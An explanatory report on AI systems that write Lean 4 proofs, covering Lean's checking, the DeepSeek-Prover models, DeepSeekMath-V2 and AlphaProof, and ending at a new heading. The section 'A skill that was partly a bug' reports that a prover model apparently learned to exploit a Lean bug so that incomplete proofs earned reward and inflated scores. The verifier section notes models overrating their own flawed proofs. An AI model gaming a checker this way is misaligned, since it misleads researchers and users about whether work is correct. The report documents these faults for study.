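# AI systems that write formal proofs in Lean 4, and whether they show a capacity for self-directed mathematical research

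## What is a formal proof in Lean 4?

Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. It is also a programming language, and people or AI systems write the proofs as code. Language models have written such code with growing success since 2024. By the end of 2026, AI systems had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and, with a mathematician guiding the work, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. How strongly such results suggest that AI can direct mathematical research depends partly on what Lean checks and what it leaves to its users.

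Mathematicians write ordinary proofs to convince each other, and they leave out routine steps that readers who know the field can fill in. A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer because there are so many steps. Writing formal proofs was slow before AI could help. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines.

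Lean itself contains no AI. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) also distinguishes Lean from programs such as Mathematica, which carry out computations but don't let the user build proofs.

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft, and Lean FRO's *About* page dates the first code to July 2013. Lean 3 appeared in January 2017. The same year, as Hales recounts, the graduate student Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl took parts of Lean's core library and started Mathlib, a separate library of mathematics that most work in Lean now depends on. Work on Lean 4 began in 2018. Lean became much better known in 2021, when its users confirmed a difficult new argument that Peter Scholze had asked them to check. In July 2023 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that now develops Lean, and volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4. Lean 4.0 was officially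 released that September. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In many programming languages, every value has a type. The value 3 is a natural number, "cat" is a piece of text, and the compiler rejects a program that tries to divide one by the other. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression in the language) of that type. Proving a theorem therefore means writing a term of the right type, and Lean checks the proof by checking that the term has that type.

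For any statements P and Q, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that swaps the two proofs in a pair, which in Lean is `fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩`. A proof that a statement holds for all natural numbers is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof of the statement for that number.

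False statements are types too, but nobody can write a term of such a type unless the logic is inconsistent. The *Propositions* page of the official Lean manual states that any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable. This matters for judging AI-written proofs because an elegant one-page proof and a million lines of case-checking have the same standing once Lean has accepted them.

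Mathematicians usually take set theory as their foundation, whereas Lean is based on a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to encode each theory in the other, given some extra assumptions about very large sets. Mathematics based on set theory can therefore also be done in Lean.

### A worked example

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write tactics, which are commands that prove the current goal or reduce it to simpler ones, and Lean builds the term from them. The following example adapts one from the *Interlude* chapter of Lean's official programming textbook and shortens the names. It defines addition from scratch, then proves that adding a number to zero gives that number.

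```lean
def plus : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | a, 0     => a
  | a, b + 1 => plus a b + 1

theorem zero_plus (m : Nat) : m = plus 0 m := by
  induction m with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    unfold plus
    rw [← ih]
```

The definition has two rules. Adding 0 on the right changes nothing, and adding b + 1 on the right is the same as adding b and then 1. Neither rule covers a zero on the left, so the theorem needs a proof. The line that begins with `theorem` gives the theorem's name, then the formal statement that m equals `plus 0 m` for any natural number m. The word `by` marks the start of the tactics.

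The tactic `induction m` splits the goal in two. To prove something for every natural number, it is enough to prove it for 0 and to show that whenever it holds for a number k it also holds for k + 1. Lean now displays both goals, with the symbol ⊢ in front of what remains to be proved:

```
case zero
⊢ 0 = plus 0 0

case succ
k : Nat
ih : k = plus 0 k
⊢ k + 1 = plus 0 (k + 1)
```

The goal for zero is easy. By the first rule `plus 0 0` is 0, so the two sides are equal by definition, and `rfl` (for reflexivity) closes the goal. In the other case the proof may use `ih`, the induction hypothesis, which is the theorem for k. The tactic `unfold plus` applies the second rule on the right-hand side and leaves

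```
⊢ k + 1 = plus 0 k + 1
```

The last tactic, `rw [← ih]`, applies the hypothesis from right to left to replace `plus 0 k` with `k` in the goal. Both sides are now `k + 1`, so Lean closes the goal automatically, and no goals remain.

Now take away the arrow. The command `rw [ih]` reads the hypothesis from left to right and replaces every k with `plus 0 k`. That is a legal step, but it makes the goal worse, and since the proof ends there Lean rejects it and reports:

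```
unsolved goals
case succ
k : Nat
ih : k = plus 0 k
⊢ plus 0 k + 1 = plus 0 (plus 0 k) + 1
```

A reader who sees `plus 0 (plus 0 k)` can guess that the rewrite went the wrong way. Using the general simplification tactic `simp` alone at the start of the second case fails with the message that it "made no progress". In a similar exercise, Lovett Software's *Addition World* shows a rewrite that fails because Lean "did not find instance of the pattern" in the goal. This feedback is more specific than a message saying only that the proof is wrong, and a language model can read it as easily as a person can.

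The whole proof also fits on one line, `induction m <;> simp [plus] <;> assumption`, where `simp` completes most of the proof in both cases. Some tactics take one small step and others perform an automated search, so the length of a Lean proof is a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty.

### What Lean checks, and what it assumes

When the tactics have finished, Lean passes the completed term to the kernel, the small part of the program that decides whether a proof is valid. Tactics can be long, clever and even faulty, since an ordinary bug in a tactic produces a bad term and the kernel rejects it. (Bugs in the kernel itself are more serious, and people have found and fixed some.)

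An unfinished proof can contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so an author can lay out a long argument as a series of unproved lemmas, check that they imply the theorem, and prove them later. A finished proof contains no `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem still depends on `sorry`, even through earlier lemmas, because Lean records each use as an axiom named `sorryAx`.

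For a normal mathematical theorem the same command lists at most three axioms, and Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains what they assert:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician groups objects by some relation, as with whole numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7, related objects become equal in the new collection.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a collection is not empty, one may pick an element of it.

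Lean derives the law of the excluded middle from its three standard axioms. Mathematicians constantly use this law, which says that every statement is either true or false. Lean's reference manual describes the three axioms as benign. Any additional axiom is a warning sign, because the proof then depends on that axiom being true.

Most proofs import Mathlib instead of starting from such bare foundations, so an author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it rather than prove it again. In October 2026 Hales put the library at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. Rothgang counted 135,000 definitions in August, many of them generated automatically, along with 770 contributors and 60 reviewers. According to Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, experts in the relevant mathematics and in Lean read each contribution so that definitions and theorem statements are what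 a mathematician would expect. The review exists because the kernel cannot check this. If someone defines "prime number" wrongly, Lean will check proofs about the wrong objects without reporting an error. The reference manual states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but cannot establish that it is the statement its author intended.

### The propose-and-check loop

Nearly every AI system that writes Lean proofs runs some version of the following loop.

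1. The system receives a formal statement with `sorry` where the proof should be.
2. A language model writes a candidate proof.
3. Lean runs the candidate and either accepts it or returns errors and unsolved goals.
4. After a rejection the model tries again, from scratch or with the errors added to its input.

Developers can also save the results and train the model on them. The software around the model is an agent framework if it lets the model plan, search Mathlib and call other tools between attempts.

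The loop suits machine learning because it checks proofs reliably without a human grader. A model can write a fluent argument in English with one wrong step that may take an expert hours to find, whereas Lean rejects any proof with a wrong step. Checking is also fast. One of the independent checkers compared on Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* page verified an export of the complete library, 112 million lines in that format, in 63 seconds. That time covers only the final check of finished terms, and running the tactics that build them takes longer. Even so, it is practical for a developer to have a model make thousands of attempts at a problem and keep the one that works.

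Two common training methods use this verdict. In each round of expert iteration, the model attempts a large set of statements, developers train it on the proofs Lean accepts, and the improved model retries the statements it missed. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, which here is usually 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. With either method, a problem the model never solves provides no accepted proof to learn from, so the training set has to include statements the model can only just prove.

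AI systems need many formal statements as exercises, but mathematicians have written far more in ordinary language than in Lean. Developers close part of this gap with autoformalization, which uses AI to translate ordinary mathematical statements or proofs into a formal language. A mistranslated statement may be false or trivially true. If it is trivially true, the kernel will not expose the error, because it accepts any valid proof of the statement as translated.

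The usual score for these systems is pass@k, the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of k attempts. The number k matters a great deal. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 nearly always does. In many fields, a score based on 1,000 attempts would overstate how useful the system is, because someone would still have to find the correct answer among the wrong ones, but in Lean the checker does this automatically. Even so, comparing a pass@1 score directly with a pass@1,000 score is a mistake, because the first measures how often a single attempt succeeds and the second how often at least one of 1,000 does.

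### Three tasks that look alike

An accepted Lean proof does not record where its argument came from, so readers can easily mistake the formalization of a known argument for the discovery of a new one.

In the loop above, the system has to prove a theorem that somebody else has chosen and written in Lean. On most benchmarks, the theorem is a competition or textbook problem that people have already solved.

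A system that translates a known proof into Lean starts with the central ideas, often from a published paper. It has to supply every detail the paper omits, which can take millions of lines. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of this kind of translation.

Finding a new result means proving something nobody had proved before. The statement may be a famous conjecture that a person typed in, or the system may have come up with it.

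The same software can do more than one of these jobs. *Statopia* (Yao, 2026) describes a prover for statistics and machine learning that follows a natural-language proof when it has one and otherwise develops the argument from the statement alone. In both cases the output is Lean code that the kernel accepts, so readers can tell whether the system translated a proof or discovered one only if they know what input it was given.

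### The stages of research

Besides proving theorems, a mathematical research project involves choosing a question, conjecturing an answer, finding an approach, checking the result and explaining it to others. Mathematicians usually go back and forth between these stages, and Lean helps with some more than others.

| Stage | What Lean can check |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Nothing |
| Conjecturing an answer | That the conjecture is a well-formed statement; its truth only once someone proves or disproves it |
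| Finding an approach | That the planned lemmas, if true, give the theorem |
| Proving | Every step |
| Checking | The logic, though not whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Explaining | Nothing |

In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who has edited a journal, points out that journal editors consider whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, while Lean addresses only correctness. For example, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people must still verify that each formal statement matches its original.

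In this report, self-directed research means research in which the AI system itself carries out these stages, including choosing the question. This definition is deliberately strict. A system that proves a conjecture its users supplied may also have found the approach, which can be the hardest part of the project, but it has not shown that it can decide what is worth proving.

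## How did the DeepSeek-Prover models learn to write proofs?

Between May 2024 and April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released three models that write Lean proofs, each with a paper on its training. All three use the propose-and-check loop described above, and the developers' main difficulty was finding enough suitable statements for the models to practise on.

The papers report scores on a common benchmark, miniF2F, whose test half contains 244 formal statements, mostly of high-school exercises and competition problems. Each problem counts for about 0.4 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points means about five to seven more problems solved.

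### Translating competition problems

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 problems in ordinary language from websites with high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions. They concentrated on algebra and number theory, whose problems usually have explicit conditions and need few special definitions. They started with DeepSeekMath-Base, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that DeepSeek had already trained on a large amount of mathematical text.

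At first the model was poor at translating English into Lean. The team therefore trained it to reproduce formal statements from Mathlib, given English versions that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written. The model then translated the whole collection.

Many of the translations were too easy, so the team had the model grade each statement from "excellent" to "poor" and discarded those graded "fair" or "poor". The team prompted it to consider relevance to current research, depth and innovativeness, which are odd criteria for competition exercises. A model trained on highly graded material solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems, while one trained on the same amount of low-graded material solved 38.1%. The grades were therefore useful for filtering exercises, but they are no evidence that the model could recognise a good research question.

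Other translations contained contradictory assumptions. One assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, which is false for z = 0. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the model would learn nothing from a proof of such a statement. The team asked the model to prove `False` from the assumptions alone and discarded the statement if Lean accepted the proof. After both filters, 712,073 statements remained.

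At least 20% of these statements were still incorrect. A false statement has no proof, so the model would have used up all its attempts on it. Xin and colleagues therefore searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation in parallel, and stopped both searches as soon as either succeeded. A proof of the negation is also a valid Lean proof, so it went into the training data too.

None of these checks reliably removes a statement that is trivially true. The paper includes an example about binomial coefficients and describes the translation as faithful. The core of the statement has the form "there is an m such that, if F(m) = X, then m = k". Choosing m = k makes this true whatever F and X are. The statement passed the checks because its assumptions are consistent and its negation is unprovable, and its proof was added to the others.

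The team then applied expert iteration to the whole cycle, including translation. With 128 attempts per problem, the model's score on the miniF2F test rose from 34.0% to 46.3% over five versions, though the last round added only 1.2 points. The final data set held about 8 million statements with proofs.

In the paper's comparisons, training on the translated problems helped most. The starting model solved 27.5% of the miniF2F test problems. Training on proofs from Mathlib raised this to 31.2%, and training on the translated problems raised it to 42.6%. The comparison is uneven because the translated set contained 13 times as much text, but in a separate experiment, just 100,000 of the 8 million translated examples were enough to reach 37.7%. The translated problems' similarity to the test probably mattered more than their quantity. Mathlib consists largely of general theory, while both the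 translated problems and the test problems come from competitions and exercises.

More attempts helped much less. Going from 128 attempts per problem to 65,536 raised the score from 46.3% to 50.0%, or nine more problems.

### Learning from rejected proofs

Expert iteration trains only on proofs that Lean accepts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) added reinforcement learning, which also uses the rejected ones. The model stayed at 7 billion parameters, and the training used about 4,500 statements that it could prove on some attempts but not on others. The model wrote 32 proofs for each statement, and each proof earned the usual reward of 1 or 0.

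A reward of 1 means more on a hard problem than on an easy one, so the training algorithm needs something to compare it with. Older methods train an additional model to predict how well an attempt should do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the formula for the resulting score, the advantage of attempt i:

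A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted proof has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two accepted proofs more likely and the six rejected ones less likely.

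If Lean had accepted only one of the eight, that proof's advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If Lean had rejected or accepted all eight, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. The team therefore chose statements of medium difficulty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods use, because GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage entirely by comparing it with the other attempts at the same prompt.

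The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the advantage applies to every token of an attempt. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives a token, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. Training then maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for some small number ε. Without the clip, one lucky proof could pull the model a long way in a single update. V1.5 also had a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

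The method is crude because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a proof has nineteen sound steps and one bad step, all twenty steps receive the same negative score.

Reinforcement learning brought modest gains. With 128 attempts per problem, V1.5's base model solved 29.7% of the miniF2F test problems. Ordinary training on example proofs raised this to 50.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. With 102,400 attempts per problem, the lead from reinforcement learning grew to 2.8 points (60.2% against 57.4%). If reinforcement learning had only made the model more likely to write proofs it could already find, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts, because the model without it would eventually have found those proofs too. Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved the model's underlying ability. The evidence suggests this, although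 the 2.8-point lead amounts to only seven problems.

V1.5 also learned to plan its proofs in words, using written reasoning called a chain of thought. The team had another DeepSeek model add comments to the training proofs, with a complete solution in ordinary language at the top and a short explanation before the tactics. This raised V1.5's score by another 2.8 points at the budget of 102,400 attempts.

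### Resuming at the first error

A model that writes a whole proof in one go cannot see the proof state after each tactic. It has to guess, and a wrong guess early on can ruin everything that follows. V1.5 therefore has a way to salvage the good part of a failed proof. Take the theorem `zero_plus` from the worked example above, and suppose that the model's last line cites a hypothesis `hk` that does not exist. Lean reports an error there. The software deletes the proof from that point on, asks Lean for the current state, and adds it as a comment:

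```lean
theorem zero_plus (m : Nat) : m = plus 0 m := by
  induction m with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    unfold plus
    /- tactic state:
       k : Nat
       ih : k = plus 0 k
       ⊢ k + 1 = plus 0 k + 1 -/
```

The model continues from here. Its input now includes the hypothesis's name, `ih`, and it may write `rw [← ih]`. It had learned to use comments of this kind by training on many proofs that contained them.

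A proof may take a wrong approach before its last valid step, so V1.5 keeps a tree of all the proof states it has reached and can resume from any of them. Each node is a proof state, and each branch is a tactic that leads from one state to another. Different tactics that produce the same state lead to the same node.

The search method, RMaxTS, has to decide which node to continue from. It starts at the root and, at each node, either stops there or follows one of the branches, choosing the option with the highest value of

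W/N + √(2 ln(N_all) / N).

Here N is the number of times the search chose this option, W is the total reward that followed, and N_all is the total number of choices made at this node. The first term is larger for options that have led to more reward, and the second is larger for options that the search has rarely chosen.

RMaxTS gives a reward of 1 whenever an attempt adds at least one new node to the tree. This rewards reaching proof states that the search has not seen before, whether or not they are closer to a proof. Rewarding only finished proofs would not guide the search, because it ends when it finds one and every reward before then would be 0. New states become harder to find as the tree grows, so older rewards are less useful for predicting where to find them. RMaxTS therefore multiplies the weight of past results by 0.99 at each later visit to the same branch, so that a result counts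 about half as much after 69 visits.

With 102,400 attempts per problem, RMaxTS solved 62.7% of the miniF2F test, while writing whole proofs independently solved 60.2%, a difference of six problems. The score fell to 61.1% without the reward for new states, to 60.7% without the discounting of old results, and to 61.1% without the comment that displays the proof state. Removing any one of these three features therefore eliminated most of the small gain.

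### Letting a larger model make the plan

V1.5's search explores many small steps without an overall plan. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) got a plan for each proof from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was good at mathematical argument but bad at writing complete Lean proofs, so they asked it only for an outline and used a specialised 7-billion-parameter prover to fill in the details.

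1. DeepSeek-V3 receives a formal statement, reasons about it in ordinary language, and writes a Lean outline. The outline consists of intermediate claims, each introduced by the word `have` and each with `sorry` in place of its proof.
2. Software turns each claim into a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as extra hypotheses.
3. The small prover tries to prove each of these subgoals.
4. If it proves them all, software puts the proofs back into the outline, which gives a complete proof of the original theorem.
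5. The team joins this proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make one training example.

The researchers kept only problems that the small prover had failed to solve as a whole but whose subgoals it had all proved. This left a few hundred examples of how to get from an informal argument to a formal proof. The paper calls these examples cold-start data because reinforcement learning begins from them.

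The team also added the subgoals to the expert-iteration exercises, since the model may be able to prove some of them even when it cannot prove the whole theorem. They added them in two forms, with and without the earlier claims as hypotheses. In a limited sense, the system was now producing its own practice problems, although each was a piece of a theorem that people had supplied.

The team built the final model by retraining DeepSeek-V3's base version on the cold-start examples and many proofs from expert iteration. They then used reinforcement learning, again with GRPO and a reward of 0 or 1. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems, or 8,192 in total. Early on, it often wrote a plan and then a proof that didn't follow it. The team added a temporary reward for including every planned claim in the final proof, and they report that this improved accuracy, especially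 on theorems that need many steps.

They also made a 7-billion-parameter version by training a small model on the large one's output and then applying the same reinforcement learning.

### One theorem from plan to proof

The paper includes the finished model's work on a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad. A single model now both plans and proves, following the pattern of the earlier pipeline. The problem asks for all integers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The formal statement already contains the answer, that (p, q, r) must be (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15), so the model only has to prove it.

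The model begins in ordinary language. Let k be the result of the division. Then k is a positive whole number, and it is less than

pqr / ((p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1)) = (1 + 1/(p − 1)) × (1 + 1/(q − 1)) × (1 + 1/(r − 1)).

Because p, q and r are at least 2, 3 and 4, the right-hand side is at most 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 = 4. So k is 1, 2 or 3, and the model checks each case. For k = 1 there are no solutions. For k = 2 the only possible p is 3, and the equation becomes (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11, which gives q = 5 and r = 15. For k = 3 the only possible p is 2, and the equation becomes (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5, which gives q = 4 and r = 8.

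Next comes the outline, lightly edited here for readability:

```lean
theorem olympiad (p q r : ℤ) (divides : (p-1)*(q-1)*(r-1) ∣ p*q*r - 1)
    (order : 1 < p ∧ p < q ∧ q < r) :
    (p, q, r) = (2, 4, 8) ∨ (p, q, r) = (3, 5, 15) := by
  have hp : p ≥ 2 := by sorry
  have hq : q ≥ 3 := by sorry
  have hr : r ≥ 4 := by sorry
  have main : (p, q, r) = (2, 4, 8) ∨ (p, q, r) = (3, 5, 15) := by sorry
  exact main
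```

In the training pipeline, each `sorry` would have become a separate task for the small prover. It would have received `hq`, for instance, as a theorem with `hp` among its hypotheses. In the printed example, the model fills the gaps itself. It proves `hp` immediately with `linarith`, a tactic that handles linear inequalities, and proves `hq` and `hr` in a few lines each.

This outline leaves nearly all of the difficulty in one subgoal, because the first three claims are easy and `main` is the original theorem again. The useful planning is in the prose. To prove `main`, the model introduces k, shows that k is positive and at most 3, splits into three cases, and derives the two factorised equations, much as it had planned. The full proof is several pages long and repeats many steps.

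The prose also contains mistakes. The model twice writes "Wait, no" and then reworks a calculation. For k = 2 and p = 4, it wrongly factorises an equation as (2q − 3)(2r − 3) = 23, but still correctly concludes that there are no solutions. The error does no harm because Lean checks only the formal proof, which uses a different argument, based on inequalities, to exclude all p ≥ 4 together.

### Scores, and what earned them

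The table gives each model's results on the miniF2F test. The V2 results are from the mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before the proof.

| Model | Parameters | Method | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover | 7 billion | Whole proofs | 128 | 46.3% |
| | | | 65,536 | 50.0% |
| V1.5 | 7 billion | Whole proofs | 128 | 51.6% |
| | | | 102,400 | 60.2% |
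| | | RMaxTS | 102,400 | 62.7% |
| | | RMaxTS, half the attempts without written reasoning | 204,800 | 63.5% |
| V2 (small) | 7 billion | Whole proofs | 1 | 58.6% |
| | | | 32 | 75.6% |
| | | | 8,192 | 82.0% |
| V2 (large) | 671 billion | Whole proofs | 1 | 61.9% |
| | | | 32 | 82.4% |
| | | | 8,192 | 88.9% |

The small V2 model solved almost as many problems in one attempt as V1.5 did in 102,400. Both have 7 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. However, the small V2 model learned from the large V2 model's proofs and could write much longer answers. Part of the difference may also come from the benchmark, because Ren and colleagues used a version of miniF2F with corrected statements.

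V2 dropped tree search. Its paper reports no experiment that removes only the subgoal training, so the separate effect of that training is unknown. The best available comparison is between V2's two modes, one that writes out its reasoning and one that produces only Lean code. With 32 attempts per problem, the large model solved 82.4% of problems with reasoning and 73.8% without.

The paper's figures rule out extra computation as the explanation for the gain, even though reasoning makes each attempt about nine times as long. Thirty-two attempts with reasoning use roughly 216,000 tokens per problem. The code-only mode still reached only 78.3% with 8,192 attempts and about 6.2 million tokens. However, the reinforcement learning was aimed at the reasoning mode, so the comparison can't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of that training.

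There is also some direct evidence that subgoals help. During training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together proved 90.2% of the 244 problems in the other half of miniF2F, nearly as many as the finished large model. But the system worked on those problems repeatedly as part of its training, so this is not a fair test of how it would do on new ones.

V2 did much worse on harder problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the large model solved 37.1% of the test problems in ProofNet, which come from undergraduate textbooks, and 49 of the 658 in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult North American competition for undergraduates. Ren and colleagues also tested V2 and DeepSeek-V3 on 15 recent problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition. V2 proved 6 in Lean, while DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to 8 in ordinary language. The researchers take this as a sign that formal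 proof is catching up with informal reasoning. The two scores are not directly comparable, though, because V2 was given the answers and had to prove them, while DeepSeek-V3 only had to find them.

### A skill that was partly a bug

In a result that looked like a discovery, the V2 paper reported that the small model, without written reasoning, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had missed. This raised the combined total from 49 to 62. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used Lean's functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the size of sets, and presented this as a skill it had learned through reinforcement learning.

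The two proofs they printed as examples are incomplete. *LeanTree* (2025) points out that both use `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a suitable lemma while a person is working and amounts to `sorry` if left in a finished proof. One of the two concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to show that any a × b block of ones satisfies ab ≤ n. The proof rewrites ab ≤ n in terms of cardinal numbers and then calls `apply?`. It never uses the orthogonality, without which the claim is false.

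Lean should have warned that the proof was unfinished, but a bug in versions before 4.20.0 could suppress the warning, and the affected theorem never went through the normal kernel check (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*). Ren and colleagues had used version 4.9.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the problem in at least three of V2's proofs, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, reran the small model and checked the axioms behind every proof Lean had accepted. They discarded 4 PutnamBench proofs at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. They also credit Ren and colleagues with reporting the exploit.

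The total of 62 is therefore too high. The effect on the large model's 49 is less clear, because the faulty PutnamBench proofs in these papers come from the small model. *LeanTree* suggests that the small model had learned to exploit `apply?` and the large one had not. Learning to exploit it would be a natural result of the training method, which gives a reward of 1 to any proof Lean accepts, even one accepted because of a bug.

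### Proofs in ordinary language, graded by a model

In November 2025 DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to proofs in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel cannot check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model trained to grade proofs, called a verifier, to supply the reward. This avoids translating problems into formal statements, but the verifier can grade a proof wrongly.

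DeepSeek's researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, a model that had to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

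This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore trained another grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. After they added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

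The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. Provided that its answer has the right format, its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0 if the model presents it as perfect, and 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults. A correct proof that the model judges to be correct earns 1. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them.

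As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, which slowed human grading. The team began to label new proofs automatically by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier confirm any faults. In the last two rounds of training, this method replaced human graders completely.

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then used the criticism to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 gradings. Human experts marked the results. The model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 gradings, and that where it fell short, it could usually identify the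 real faults in its own proof. Passing all 64 gradings is good evidence that a proof is right, but the gradings come from one model, which may miss the same error each time.

DeepSeek does not appear to have published another model dedicated to Lean since V2, and its later work on formal proof uses a general-purpose model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a score of 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam competition. The system had a large computing budget, reasoned in ordinary language, and used formal verification to find gaps in the arguments.

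## What did later specialised provers add?

AlphaProof learns to estimate how far each proof state is from a finished proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 explored many proof states without such an estimate. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, shortly before V1.5 appeared, but published the full method only in November 2025.

### Estimating the distance to a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which builds a proof one tactic at a time. Its network of 3 billion parameters reads the current goals and hypotheses, suggests promising tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. Lean runs each suggested tactic, and every valid one adds a state to a search tree. The search ends when AlphaProof proves the statement in Lean, proves it false, or reaches its search limit.

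AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it uses, so a state that needs T more tactics has the value −T. If a tactic splits the goal into subgoals that need 3 and 5 tactics, the value after the split is −5, not −8. Hubert and colleagues chose to count only the longest branch because this encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

At each state, the search follows the tactic with the highest value of

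γ^(T − 1) + c × P × √N_all / (N + 1).

Here T is the estimated number of tactics still needed, and γ is a number slightly below 1. P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_all is the total for all tactics at that state, and c sets the weight of exploration. With γ = 0.98, for example, the first term is 0.83 when ten tactics remain and 0.37 when fifty remain. The second term rewards exploration, as in RMaxTS, but also gives more weight to tactics with a higher P. When a tactic leaves several subgoals, the search instead favours the hardest one, which avoids wasted effort because one unprovable subgoal makes the whole branch fail.

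AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Most of its skill came from reinforcement learning on some 80 million formal statements, which a version of Google's Gemini model had produced by translating about 1 million problems, each in several ways. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the Gemini model's translations were right 60% of the time. Wrong translations were still usable for training because AlphaProof, like the first DeepSeek-Prover, also learned from disproofs. It concentrated on statements it solved on some attempts but not others, and it learned only from successful attempts, much as in expert iteration.

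The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is a Google AI chip), and the reinforcement learning took another 80,000. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

### Training on variants of the target

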